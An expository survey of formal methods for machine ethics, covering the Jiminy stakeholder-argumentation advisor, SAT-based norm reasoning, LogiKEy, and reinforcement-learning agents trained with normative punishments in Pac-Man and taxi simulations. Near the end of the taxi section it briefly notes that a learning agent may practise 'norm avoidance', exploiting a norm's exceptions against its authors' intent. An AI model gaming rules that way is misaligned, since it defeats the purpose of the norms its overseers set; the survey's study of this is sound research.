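The doctor whose patient has threatened someone cannot both call the police and keep the secret, so she cannot decide from three conflicting lists of norms alone. A machine that has to satisfy its manufacturer, its users and the law has the same problem. The Jiminy advisor, designed by Liao and colleagues, is a component that takes every stakeholder's norms as input and recommends what the machine should do. It turns the norms into arguments and works out which arguments can be accepted together. Liao and colleagues did not want to decide moral questions by majority or have the same stakeholder prevail every time.

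### Arguments and defeat

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a way of deciding which arguments to accept without looking at their content. He drew each argument as a point, with an arrow from it to every argument that it defeats. Suppose people are arguing about the cottage:

- **Sale:** the buyer signed the contract, so he owns the cottage and may sell it.
- **Forgery:** somebody forged the signature, so there is no contract.
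- **Records:** the bank's records show that the buyer signed the contract himself.

Forgery defeats Sale, and Records defeats Forgery. Nothing defeats Records, so we accept it and reject Forgery. Nothing we accept then defeats Sale, so we accept it too.

Larger graphs need definitions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member defeats another. It defends an argument if it contains a reply to every opponent, that is, if some member defeats each argument that defeats the one in question. A complete extension is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. A graph may have several complete extensions, and there are different ways of choosing among them:

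| Extension | Definition | Two arguments that defeat each other | Three arguments in a circle, each defeating the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The smallest complete extension | Accept neither | Accept none |
| Preferred | A complete extension that no larger one contains | Accept either one | Accept none |
| Stable | A conflict-free set that defeats every argument outside it | Accept either one | No such set exists |

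Liao and colleagues use preferred extensions in their main example. The grounded extension is unique and quick to compute, but it often contains no recommendation. Stable extensions offer solid reasons, but sometimes no stable extension exists. An unresolved clash produces two or more preferred extensions, and the designer then has to deal with the clash.

### From norms to arguments

Pigozzi and van der Torre build arguments out of norms. Each argument is a sequence of their triples of brute fact, institutional fact and duty, with ⊤ in any place that is still empty. A Chinese applicant to their university has this one:

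1. (passport, ⊤, ⊤): he has a Chinese passport.
2. (passport, citizen, ⊤): the passport counts as Chinese citizenship.
3. (passport, citizen, no copy): Chinese citizens must not provide certified copies of their passports.

An opponent can attack any step, and a successful attack on the second step also brings down the third.

The university has an argument for the opposite conclusion, since online applicants count as prospective students, who must send a certified copy. Priorities decide which argument defeats the other. Every norm has a number, and facts have infinite priority so that no duty can defeat a fact. An argument takes the priority of its last regulative norm, and if there is a tie, the constitutive norms decide. Here both regulative norms have priority 4, but the norm about citizenship has priority 3 and the norm about prospective students only 2. The applicant wins, and the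 university should adapt its procedure. (As printed, the definition of attack lets an argument attack another whenever its regulative priority is at least as high, which would make the tie-break useless. The example requires "higher".)

Liao and colleagues drop the numbers, because stakeholders may not agree on any overall ranking. The rank of an argument depends only on its kind:

- Brute facts outrank institutional facts and obligations.
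- Institutional facts outrank obligations.
- Permissions outrank obligations.
- Two obligations have equal rank, and two permissions never defeat each other.

Ranking facts above obligations prevents wishful thinking. If there is a dog, that fact defeats the duty to have no dog, so no extension contains a violated duty. Ranking permissions above obligations lets permissions act as exceptions to them.

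An argument attacks another if its conclusion is listed as a contrary of something the other argument concludes along the way. The attack succeeds, and counts as a defeat, if the attacker ranks at least as high. If the attacker ranks lower, the attacked argument defeats it instead. Without this reversal, a failed attack could leave two incompatible conclusions in the same extension.

### The smart speaker

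The smart speaker has collected data and found signs of a critical danger to society, and its manufacturer is registered in Norway. Three stakeholders supply two norms each:

| Stakeholder | Norm | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Law | If the manufacturer made the device, the device must comply with the law | regulative |
| Law | Doing business legally in Norway requires compliance with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation | regulative |
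| Household | Devices that collect data must protect their users' privacy | regulative |
| Household | Devices that find a threat must report it to the authorities | regulative |
| Manufacturer | If the device finds a threat, it must collect data without users' explicit permission | regulative |
| Manufacturer | Being registered in Norway counts as doing business legally there | constitutive |

All the arguments that conflict are arguments for obligations, so they have equal rank and every attack is a defeat:

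| The duty to | Defeats the duty to |
|---|---|
| Protect privacy | comply with the law, report the threat, collect data |
| Collect data | comply with the law, protect privacy, comply with the GDPR |
| Comply with the law | protect privacy |
| Comply with the GDPR | collect data |
| Report the threat | (none) |

Jiminy looks for a recommendation at four levels. It starts with each stakeholder alone, then pools the arguments they have already made, then pools their norms so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. Finally, it applies norms that favour one stakeholder over another. If the extensions at a level contain no conflicting duties, Jiminy can recommend every duty that appears in any of them. For the speaker, the levels give the following sets of duties:

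| Level | Duties |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder alone | Law: comply with the law. Household: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data |
| Arguments pooled | {collect data, report the threat} or {protect privacy} |
| Norms pooled | {comply with the law, report the threat, comply with the GDPR} or {collect data, report the threat} or {protect privacy, comply with the GDPR} |
| Law given priority | {comply with the law, report the threat, comply with the GDPR} |

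At the first level, each stakeholder's duty conflicts with the other two. Pooling the arguments reduces the three positions to two. "Collect data" and "protect privacy" defeat each other, so no extension contains both. Each also defeats the duty to comply with the law. That duty defeats "protect privacy" in return, but not "collect data". Only "protect privacy" could defend it against "collect data", but the duty conflicts with "protect privacy", so it belongs to neither extension. The household's own privacy norm had defeated its duty to report the threat, but that duty is reinstated wherever the manufacturer's argument defeats the norm.

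Recomputing the defeats from the list of contraries gives the same two preferred extensions that Liao and colleagues report. Their summary of the defeats leaves out the one from "protect privacy" to "collect data", although their text includes it. Without that defeat, the only preferred extension would be the one with "collect data" and "report the threat".

Pooling the norms creates a new argument. The law requires any company that does business legally in Norway to comply with the GDPR, but the law's list has no norm about which companies do business there legally. The manufacturer's list has that norm but none about the GDPR. With both lists, one can reason from the registration to legal business, and from there to the duty to comply. None of the three stakeholders could derive this duty alone, and pooling their finished arguments would not produce it either.

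The new duty can defeat "collect data", so it also defends the duty to comply with the law. This makes a third set of duties possible. The number of dilemmas, counted as pairs of duties that conflict across the different sets, rises from two to five. Liao and colleagues admit that pooling the norms makes things worse here, since it adds dilemmas and resolves none of the old ones.

They also give an example in which pooling the norms helps. They replace the norm about the GDPR with a permission for companies that do business legally in Norway not to protect users' privacy. They report a single extension, in which the speaker must comply with the law and report the threat. But this requires the permission to defeat the duty to collect data as well as the duty to protect privacy. The list of contraries does not pair "collect data without permission" with "do not protect privacy", and it would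 be odd to add that pair, since collecting data without permission is a way of not protecting privacy. If the permission defeats only the duty to protect privacy, the single extension instead requires the speaker to collect data and report the threat. Both results remove the dilemma, but in the second the manufacturer prevails over the law.

### A conflict that runs one way

The household's own privacy and reporting norms clash. Constrained output selects the maximal sets of norms whose duties are consistent, which gives two solutions, one that keeps the privacy norm and one that keeps the reporting norm. Argumentation gives only one solution, which is to protect privacy. The list of contraries lets the duty to protect privacy defeat the duty to report but not the reverse, so nothing can defend the duty to report.

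The difference would be serious for a speaker that answered only to its household. Liao and colleagues' example of the threat is a situation in which many people die. The speaker would not report it because somebody had entered a conflict in one direction only.

They say that the contraries follow from the meanings of the terms, but "protect privacy" and "report the threat" seem to exclude each other. One-way contraries are more natural for assumptions. Evidence of violence should override the assumption that a patient is harmless, but not vice versa. Neither of the household's duties is such an assumption.

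If we enter the conflict in both directions, the household has two extensions again. We can also keep the one-way entry and ask only for the largest conflict-free sets, which need not defend their members. Liao and colleagues prove that, for the triggered norms, these sets match the maximal sets of norms one to one, provided all permissive norms are kept.

The legal duty also drops out when the arguments are pooled, because the engineers recorded that "collect data" defeats "comply with the law" but not the reverse. If each could defeat the other, pooling would already give three sets, including {comply with the law, report the threat}.

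Every formal model needs choices like these, but this one seems to be in the wrong place. Whether privacy matters more than reporting a threat is a moral question, and the household could have answered it with a norm that others could read and criticise. It would be safer to treat every conflict between duties as symmetric and to express any preference between them as a norm.

### Choosing a stakeholder by context

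When pooling the norms leaves a dilemma, Jiminy uses stakeholder selection norms, which say whose arguments take priority in a given context. The speaker has three:

- If the device collects data, the law takes priority over the manufacturer.
- If the device finds a threat, the law takes priority over the household.
- If there is no threat, the household takes priority over the law.

The first two apply. The duty to comply with the law now defeats the duties to protect privacy and to collect data, and neither can defeat it. The GDPR duty also defeats the duty to collect data. The only set left requires the speaker to comply with the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat.

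Selection norms have conditions, and stakeholders may dispute whether those conditions hold. To handle this, Liao and colleagues adapt a method that Gerhard Brewka published in 1994:

1. Take a candidate set of arguments, including any arguments about who has priority.
2. Revise the defeats according to the priorities in that set.
3. Keep the set only if it is an extension under the revised defeats.

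The set chosen after the revision may not have been an option before it. For example, if we delete the norm about the GDPR, the sets before the revision are {collect data, report the threat} and {protect privacy}, but the set chosen afterwards is {comply with the law, report the threat}. Brewka's original method would have returned nothing here, because it also required the chosen set to be an extension under the defeats that held before the revision.

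A further condition is meant to stop stakeholders from giving themselves priority. Suppose the law takes priority in life-threatening situations, and the law's own constitutive norm classifies the situation as life-threatening. The law would then gain priority through its own classification. To prevent this, Liao and colleagues require the institutional facts and priorities in a set to be acceptable before any stakeholder has priority. This works when another stakeholder's classification defeats the law's and the law's cannot defeat it in return. If the household's and the law's classifications defeat each other, both survive, and the law has priority in one extension but not in the other, so the dilemma remains unresolved.

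The selection norms also produce a strange result when the speaker has established that there is no threat. The household then takes priority over the law, and the recommendation is to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR but not to "comply with the law". Nobody could follow this advice as worded, because the GDPR is a law. The cause is again the list of contraries, which treats complying with the law and protecting privacy as always incompatible.

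### Ranking values instead

An earlier version of the design ranked values. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, considered the case of the smart home and the teenager's marijuana. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. Eight norms come from the family, the manufacturer and the law, and each has one or more values attached to it. They lead to the following arguments:

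- **Parents:** smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, so the house should tell the parents, and once they know, it should not tell the police.
- **Manufacturer:** the company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them unless the law requires it.
- **Law:** a minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, so the house should tell the police.
- **Child:** if the marijuana is for a medical purpose, the law's norm does not apply.
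- **Sensors:** the marijuana is for recreation.

The sensors defeat the child's argument. The law's argument and the two arguments against calling the police defeat each other, so there are two preferred extensions, one in which the house calls the police and one in which it does not.

Liao and colleagues choose between the extensions by comparing the values that each extension's arguments promote, using a given ranking: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. The arguments against calling the police promote every value except legality, while the argument for calling them promotes only legality and health.

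The result depends on how one extends the ranking from single values to sets. Under the democratic principle, a set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks every other value, so the house calls the police. This principle lets one value outweigh five. Under the elitist principle, a set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some single value in the other set. Health, the lowest value, is in both sets, so the two sets tie. If the family ranked responsibility above legality, the house would not call the police under the democratic principle.

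In 2019, Liao and colleagues expected certification authorities to rank values when they approved a system for sale, though users might set the ranking for a system that could do little harm. In the 2023 paper, they decline to fix any overall ranking of stakeholders, purposes or values, since there may be no agreement on one. They compare stakeholders to sovereign states, none of which ranks above the others in international law.

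Selection norms improve on a single ranking, which cannot express that a household may reasonably want the law to prevail when lives are at risk and its own wishes to prevail otherwise. But they are still rankings, each limited to a context, and somebody has to write them.

### Who writes the selection norms?

Liao and colleagues assume that the selection norms are given and say only that their source depends on the domain. They describe these norms as a second layer of protection against stakeholders who put biased norms in their own lists, but that protection depends on who writes the selection norms.

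These people can change the speaker's decision by changing one selection norm, even if none of the three stakeholders changes a norm. Suppose the household, rather than the law, takes priority when the speaker finds a threat. The household then outranks the law, and the law outranks the manufacturer, so the speaker must protect privacy and comply with the GDPR, and it does not report the threat.

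The formal definition also limits selection norms in a way that seems unintended. It compares two arguments only by the stakeholders they do not share, and if only one argument has unshared stakeholders, that argument automatically takes priority. The GDPR argument uses norms from the law and the manufacturer, including the manufacturer's norm about registration, while the argument for collecting data uses only the manufacturer's norms. The GDPR argument would therefore defeat the manufacturer's duty to collect data even if the selection norms ranked the manufacturer above everyone else. One could defend a preference for arguments with wider support, but a stakeholder whose norm supplies one step of an argument does not necessarily support its conclusion.

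Stakeholders can also write their norms strategically. In 2019, Liao and colleagues pointed out that whoever submits norms last, after reading everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage. They suggested studying this with social choice theory, which examines how groups combine preferences. If all stakeholders submitted their norms at once, none could react to the others, though all would need to be able to revise their norms later.

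Simultaneous submission would not stop a stakeholder from exploiting the rule that permissions outrank obligations, whoever wrote them. Suppose the manufacturer adds a permission not to protect privacy when the device finds a threat. As soon as Jiminy pools the arguments, this permission defeats the household's privacy duty, and the only set left is {collect data, report the threat}. Liao and colleagues suggest that in sensitive applications Jiminy might stop at the earliest level without a dilemma, so that it favours stakeholders only when necessary. Jiminy would then stop here, with the outcome the manufacturer wants.

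If Jiminy continued to the final level, the law's priority would restore the duty to comply with the law. But selection norms only reorder arguments of the same kind, so they cannot make an obligation prevail over a permission. The manufacturer could add two more permissions, excusing the device from complying with the law and with the GDPR, and the duty to collect data would then survive at every level from then on. This reverses Bulygin's case of Rex and his Minister, because here a lower authority can permit whatever a higher one has forbidden.

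Because the norms are public, the other stakeholders would probably notice such permissions and object. But an objection has no effect on the calculation unless somebody changes the norms. A simple fix would be to let a permission defeat another stakeholder's obligation only if the permission's author ranks at least as high as that stakeholder in the context.

### When a dilemma remains

Selection norms may not cover a case, or stakeholders may disagree about whether the norms' conditions hold. Liao and colleagues consider two responses to a dilemma that remains unresolved after all four levels. Jiminy could let the machine choose freely among its available actions, or it could pass on the duties from a largest group of extensions that do not conflict. They give no general rule for choosing between these responses, since the right one may depend on the machine and the situation.

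Leaving the choice to the machine's ordinary program is acceptable if the remaining options are about equally good. It is much less acceptable if one option is to ignore a threat to many people, because the unresolved cases are likely to be the ones stakeholders care about most. In an extended abstract of the work, Liao and colleagues propose ultimate defaults for such cases. Designers can specify these defaults in advance because they already know which situations are morally sensitive.

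Their reason for not settling every case before anyone uses the machine is that its stakeholders can change during its lifetime. With separate lists of norms, engineers can add or remove a stakeholder without redoing the whole analysis, and can still see who supported which decision. A table of agreed verdicts would be simpler for a device with few situations to handle and owners who rarely change, but much harder to maintain for a speaker that is sold in many countries and passes from one household to another.

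Time also matters because each level adds arguments or defeats, and Liao and colleagues say that this can make the number of candidate extensions grow exponentially. For a self-driving car, they suggest starting with the separate stakeholders and moving up through the levels until a deadline. They expect higher levels to generally give better recommendations, but the speaker example does not support this at every step, since pooling the norms produced more dilemmas than pooling the arguments.

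Designers also have to decide how much power the recommendation has. If the machine has no moral reasoning of its own, Jiminy can act as a governor that blocks the actions it does not recommend. If the machine does reason morally, it can hand certain situations over to Jiminy, or its own reasoner can act as another stakeholder with its own list of norms. Liao and colleagues consider a switch that would let users turn Jiminy off. This would give the household the final decision, which would be hard to reconcile with a selection norm that puts the law first when there is a threat.

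### Why not vote?

Liao and colleagues give little justification for rejecting majority rule. They concede that argumentation, like voting, can end in ties, but think the explanations it provides make up for this.

Voting does better in some cases, such as that of the patient who has been violent before and will not name the person he means to attack. Two of the doctor's three lists of norms require her to call the police, so a vote would settle the matter. In Jiminy, two arguments with the same conclusion count for no more than one, so "this is a serious threat" and "this is not a serious threat" defeat each other. The doctor then has a dilemma until somebody writes a selection norm. People who distrust whoever writes the selection norms may reasonably prefer to vote.

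However, the result of a vote depends on who counts as a separate voter. A manufacturer could ask for one vote for its designers and another for its shareholders. This would not help it in Jiminy, where repeating an argument gives no advantage. Voting would not settle the smart speaker case either, because each of the three stakeholders, taken alone, wants something different.

Voting on actions also misses duties that stakeholders could derive only by combining their norms. Nobody would have proposed the GDPR duty at the first level, because it depends on norms from two lists. The stakeholders could vote on norms instead, but this can produce a duty that most of them would reject. Suppose the law and the household accept that a registered company does business legally, the household and the manufacturer accept that such a company must comply with the GDPR, and nobody else accepts either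 norm. Each norm has a majority, and together they imply the duty, but a majority would reject it because only the household accepts both norms.

Argumentation and voting could be combined. In 2019, Liao and colleagues left open whether the choice between extensions should take the number of stakeholders into account. Stakeholders could use argumentation to find the consistent options and then vote on those, or they could vote on the selection norms before they know which cases will arise. Voting on the norms seems more attractive because it gives the people affected some control over them and keeps the reasons for each decision.

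### Explaining a recommendation

An explanation in Jiminy starts from an argument for the recommended action and shows which facts and norms the argument uses. It then goes through the counterarguments one at a time to show why the argument is acceptable. Liao and colleagues also want explanations to be contrastive, following psychological and social research on explanation. People usually want to know why the speaker reported the threat rather than protecting their privacy, and the graph contains the arguments for both actions.

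A member of the household who asks that question could get the following answer:

1. The speaker found a threat, and your own norms require devices that find threats to report them.
2. Your privacy norm stands against this, but the duty to comply with the law defeats it.
3. The privacy norm cannot defeat the duty to comply with the law in return, because the law takes priority over the household when the device finds a threat.

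The same information can be presented as a dialogue in which the user raises objections and the system answers each with the argument that defeats it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) likewise suggests that argumentation may make a machine's decisions easier to explain by giving people a sense of what led to what. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu use Jiminy as an example of how argumentation can make reasoning transparent, and leave dialogue to future work. The University of Luxembourg has since presented a Dialogue Jiminy and now calls the 2023 system "Autonomous Jiminy".

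Liao and colleagues link explanation to the GDPR, which gives people affected by automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Engineers can prove mathematically which actions a system will take in which situations. Such a proof may satisfy a regulator but is of little use to most users.

The household's answer is clear and accurate, and its third step gives the danger as the reason the law takes priority. A user might still ask why a threat should put the law first, and the graph contains no argument for the selection norm that would explain this. The second step is weaker still. The speaker could comply with many laws and still protect privacy, so the user would want to know which law required her to give up her privacy. The system contains no explanation of the conflict beyond the fact that somebody listed the two duties as contraries.

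## Software and experiments

A person can work out the cottage buyer's duties on paper, but a data protection law contains too many norms for that, so researchers have written programs to apply them. Some tests check whether a program can compute what the norms imply, and others check whether a machine behaves better when it has norms to follow. Passing the first kind of test does not guarantee passing the second, because a program can correctly compute what a bad set of norms implies.

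### Norms as satisfiability problems

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a given formula can be made true. "Dog or fence, and no dog" is satisfiable, because it is true on a plot with a fence and no dog, but "dog and no dog" is not. In *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, Steen breaks reasoning with norms down into a series of such problems, which existing programs called SAT solvers can answer. His program, *rio*, covers eight output operators, which are the four main operations and their throughput variants. It also covers sixteen constrained set-ups, because each operator can return either the obligations that every maximal set of norms supports (the sceptical option) or those that at least one supports (the credulous option).

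The basic step is to test whether a norm's condition follows from the facts. The solver checks whether the facts and the negation of the condition can be true together. If they can't, the condition must hold, and the norm is triggered. Each main operation uses this step differently:

- **Simple-minded output:** test each norm once. Ten norms need ten tests.
- **Reusable output:** repeat the tests in each round of detachment, leaving out norms already triggered. Ten norms need at most 55 tests.
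- **Basic output:** find the smallest sets of norms in which at least one norm must apply, and join the consequences in each set with "or".
- **Reusable basic output:** add an ordinary conditional "if a then x" to the facts for every norm (a, x), then continue as for basic output.

When the buyer's ownership is in dispute, neither "owner" nor "not owner" follows from the facts, so neither norm about identity cards is triggered alone. But the negations of the two conditions contradict each other, so one of the norms must apply, and both require a card. Specialised programs can find all the smallest such contradictory sets, although their number can grow exponentially with the size of the code. For reusable basic output, the added conditionals imply that the buyer has a card, which triggers the duty to carry it.

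The method for reusable basic output also reveals a weakness in the operation itself. Suppose one norm requires a fence if there is a dog, another requires an open gate if there is no dog, and a tenant has a dog but no fence. The facts contradict the conditional "if dog, then fence". A contradiction implies every condition, so it triggers every norm in the code, including the one for tenants without dogs. Constrained output avoids this by dropping the violated norm.

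To find the maximal sets for constrained output, the procedure starts with the whole code. If the output is inconsistent with the constraints, it tries every set with one norm fewer, and so on. In the worst case it has to examine every subset of the code, or 1,024 sets for ten norms and over a billion for thirty.

The procedure should check whether a set is contained in one it has already accepted, but the printed version does not. In Chisholm's example, it correctly accepts {(a, t), (¬a, ¬t)}. It also rejects {(⊤, a), (a, t)}, removes (⊤, a), and then wrongly accepts {(a, t)}, a subset of the first set. On its own, (a, t) yields no obligation for a man who stays at home, so the sceptical option would no longer give him the duty not to tell his neighbours he is coming. *rio* gives the correct answer for this example, so the program presumably discards such sets.

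### Listing obligations or checking one

Most earlier work on automating input/output logic dealt with checking whether a given formula is obligatory. *rio* can instead find all the obligations in a situation. There are infinitely many, since everything that follows from an obligation is also in the output, so the program returns a finite basis from which the rest follow. Checking a particular obligation then requires solving one more SAT problem.

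Steen argues that an agent in an unfamiliar situation needs the list, because otherwise it has to guess which obligations to check and may miss an important one. Some obligations are hard to guess because no single norm contains them. This happens in his main case study, a 2020 dispute between two courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union had approved a bond-buying programme of the European Central Bank. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow the ruling because it held that the ruling contained a serious error of method and therefore exceeded the European court's powers.

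The formal version has nine norms. One requires the German court to follow the European court, and another forbids it to follow a ruling that exceeds the European court's powers. Two further norms express the courts' opposing views on whether the ruling was methodically sound. Without constraints, the norms contradict one another and everything becomes obligatory. With constraints and the sceptical option, the result depends on the ranking of the norms:

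| Ranking | Result for the German court |
|---|---|
| None | It must follow the ruling if the ruling is sound |
| The ban on following a ruling beyond the European court's powers outranks the general duty to follow | It must follow the ruling exactly if the ruling is sound |
| The German court's view of soundness also comes first | It must not follow the ruling |
| The European court's view of soundness comes first instead | It must follow the ruling |

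The program shows what follows from each ranking, but the user has to supply the ranking, which is what the courts disagreed about. *rio* also has only one kind of norm. Whether a ruling is sound seems to be a matter for constitutive norms, but *rio* represents it as an obligation, so Steen has to read "the ruling ought to be unsound" as "the ruling must be considered unsound". Steen leaves permissions for future work, so the program cannot yet run the complete cottage code.

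A larger obstacle is that *rio* handles only propositional logic, which cannot express "every company" or "some user". Livio Robaldo and colleagues have encoded much of the GDPR in a version of input/output logic that can. Steen says his main motivation is reasoning with such encodings, and he plans to extend *rio* to them next.

### How hard are the computations?

Theorists have established how hard these tasks are in the worst case. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses defeasible deontic logic, a faster alternative to input/output logic. Rules in this logic connect basic sentences and their negations, and can have exceptions and priorities.

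| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Check one obligation without constraints, for any of the four main operations | coNP-complete |
| Check whether at least one maximal set supports an obligation | NP^NP-complete |
| Check whether every maximal set supports an obligation | coNP^NP-complete |
| Derive all conclusions in defeasible deontic logic | linear time |

For a coNP-complete problem, one counterexample proves the answer is "no", but no known method is fast in every case. The two problems about maximal sets are harder, and would probably remain slow in the worst case even on a computer that could solve any SAT problem in one step. Linear time means the work grows in proportion to the size of the code.

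These results do not show how long a real code would take, since worst cases may be rare. Steen gives no timings, explaining that only a few small benchmark problems exist. He concedes that his method is slower than direct ones for checking only a single obligation.

The one timing for argumentation comes from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz's 2026 doctoral thesis, where computing the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds on average. The Jiminy advisor uses preferred extensions in its main example, so this figure does not show that Jiminy would be fast enough for a self-driving car.

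### LogiKEy

Users of *rio* must choose from one family of logics, whereas LogiKEy, a framework by Benzmüller and colleagues, is for people who have not yet decided which logic they need. It uses higher-order logic, which can express general statements about properties and functions as well as about things. Higher-order logic already has several powerful theorem provers, including Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III, so nobody has to write a new prover for each deontic logic.

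The user defines the deontic logic within higher-order logic. A sentence becomes a function that gives its truth value in each possible world. For example, if Rwv means that v is an ideal alternative to w, then Op in standard deontic logic, evaluated at w, becomes "for every v, if Rwv, then p is true in v". A prover can then treat statements about obligation as ordinary formulas of higher-order logic. Programs called model finders search for counterexamples, which can show that a conclusion does not follow.

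The work has three layers: the logic at the bottom, the ethical or legal theory written in it, and the examples to which the theory applies. Someone might enter the first translation of Chisholm's sentences into standard deontic logic and discover the contradiction. They could then try a different logic, such as Åqvist's system E, which Benzmüller and colleagues have already encoded.

Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that decidable problems generally remain decidable after translation, and that the provers pass them on to specialised programs, including SAT solvers. They applied the framework to the GDPR and to a moral theory of the philosopher Alan Gewirth, and take these case studies as evidence that undecidability is often not an obstacle. Their claim is about efficient experimentation by someone designing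 a theory, who can tolerate longer delays than a machine that must act at once.

LogiKEy also does not replace *rio*. Steen reports that only basic output and reusable basic output have suitable translations into modal logic. Benzmüller and co-authors used these translations to encode the two operators. No such translation is available for the other operators or for constrained output.

### Punishing violations during training

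Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number as a reward, and it gradually learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Programmers can discourage an action by making its reward negative, but they must first identify which actions to discourage.

In one of Neufeld's examples, drivers may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To recognise the permission as an exception to the prohibition, a program needs a constitutive norm by which turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs constitutive norms that define safety, such as one by which moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

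Neufeld's software translates each situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic while the agent is training. If a theorem prover can derive that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent receives a punishment. An earlier system by Neufeld and colleagues (2021) used the same prover to block forbidden actions, and chose the least bad action if all were forbidden. Alcaraz objects that a filter that considers only the current action can permit one that makes a later violation unavoidable. An agent that learns from punishments can take later violations into account.

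The test used a simplified version of the computer game Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts earns points. Earlier researchers had forbidden their "vegan" Pac-Man to eat ghosts. Neufeld instead required Pac-Man to be benevolent and used further norms to define benevolence. The agent learned the same behaviour as under the simple ban, much as the two versions of the law on fenced fields produced the same violations. Two ways of balancing compliance against points led to the same best strategy, and Neufeld reports that the method worked whatever the size of the punishment. This shows that an agent can learn from norms that do not directly mention the forbidden act. It is weaker evidence about ethics, because the designer knew from the start which behaviour the norms should produce.

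### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz combined Neufeld's approach with arguments from stakeholders, as in the Jiminy advisor, but here the arguments are about whether a norm applies in the current situation. Suppose a taxi has stopped on the road to pick up a customer. The taxi company argues that the ban on stopping should not apply to taxis. A counterargument from the law, that there is a parking space nearby, defeats the company's argument and restores the ban, so the agent receives a violation signal of −1.

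It keeps this signal separate from its ordinary reward and learns to predict both. In another of Alcaraz's examples, a customer is waiting near a parking space and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then chooses the one with the highest reward, so it drives at 50. It would not accept more expected violations for any reward, however large. If every available action violated one norm, the actions would tie and the agent would choose by reward alone. In a moral dilemma, it would therefore do whatever suited its task best, unless somebody gave the norms different weights.

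Alcaraz also tested a more tolerant agent, which accepts slightly more expected violations than the minimum if this brings a higher reward. The tolerance applies to each decision separately, so an agent with a tolerance of one violation can still commit more than one over a whole journey.

The simulated town was a grid of 100 squares, divided into road, pavement and walls. The taxi earned 100 points for delivering a passenger and lost points for taking time or hitting a wall. Three norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road, and the last two had exceptions that could be argued over on behalf of the company and the law. Picking up one passenger meant stopping on the road. The other was at a parking space, but the taxi lost 5 points for choosing that one. In the first two versions, each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary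 processor.

| Version | What was different | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Nothing (the basic version) | Reward of 77, where the best possible without violations was 79 |
| Taxi-B | No time penalty before the pick-up, and a bonus for picking someone up | Best possible reward, 140.5, with no violations |
| Taxi-C | A 10% chance that the speed limit applied despite an exception, to imitate a human override | The agent complied, including when the override was in force |
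| Taxi-D | A tempting short cut across the pavement | The strict agent kept to the road. The tolerant one took the short cut, with one violation and a higher reward |

(Alcaraz writes that the strict agent in Taxi-D "stayed on the pavement", but this must be a slip for the road.)

The agent lost two points in Taxi-A because it could not tell when morning was about to end, and stepped back instead of picking up its passenger. Violations fell quickly during training, even though the agent still chose at least 10% of its actions at random to explore.

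These results show that the method works in a small world with a few clear norms, but not how much the stakeholders' arguments contribute, because both agents used them. Alcaraz did not test a taxi without norms or one with fixed norms but no arguments, so there is no baseline for the violations or the rewards. A low number of violations can also be misleading, because an agent may learn norm avoidance, exploiting the conditions under which a norm does not apply instead of acting as its authors intended.

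### Where do the norms come from?

In the taxi experiments, Alcaraz wrote the norms and both stakeholders' arguments himself. He acknowledges that ordinary users may lack the time or expertise for this, and that people who write arguments by hand may overlook exceptions. His program ARIA is meant to extract the reasons from records of past decisions.

ARIA explains a norm or decision that someone has already identified. It starts with an argument for that norm or decision and adds attacks between features of the cases one at a time, searching for the graph that predicts the recorded decisions with the fewest errors. If two graphs make equally few errors, it chooses the smaller one. A person can read the resulting graph, and the learning agent could use it to decide when a norm applies.

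Alcaraz compared three versions of ARIA with a standard classification method, the support vector machine. The programs learned from 70% of each set of data and then predicted the rest, and he averaged the accuracy over ten runs:

| Data | Support vector machine | ARIA | With added arguments for missing features | With support as well as attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 95.6% | 95.7% | not run | 95.9% |
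| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 70.7% |
| Irises | 96.0% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| Wines | 99.1% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 96.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5% | 94.3% | 93.1% | 97.0% |

Basic ARIA averages 91.5% and the support vector machine 89.5%, but this lead comes entirely from the heart disease data. Without them, the support vector machine averages 95.9% and basic ARIA 93.9%. A two-point loss may be reasonable in exchange for a readable diagram. None of these tests concerns norms, though, and recognising an iris from its petals is quite different from finding out when people think a rule should have an exception.

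A smaller test used 200 cases from the Moral Machine experiment, and two versions of ARIA predicted 98.4% of the choices in the test data. In one case, a car can spare two people who are crossing legally or five who are crossing illegally. The basic version's graph supports sparing the two because they are crossing legally and the number of children is the same either way. This comes closer to a moral exception, but the accuracy figure only measures how well the graph predicts people's choices, not whether those choices were right or whether people actually had the reasons in the graph.

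ARIA leaves the discovery of norms to other programs. Alcaraz reviewed the methods developed for this over the past fifteen years. Many look for patterns in what people do, or for signs that people punish certain acts. A prohibition is hard to detect if everyone obeys it, because nobody is punished. A habit can also be mistaken for a duty. For example, people who work on the tenth floor nearly always take the lift, but they are not obliged to.

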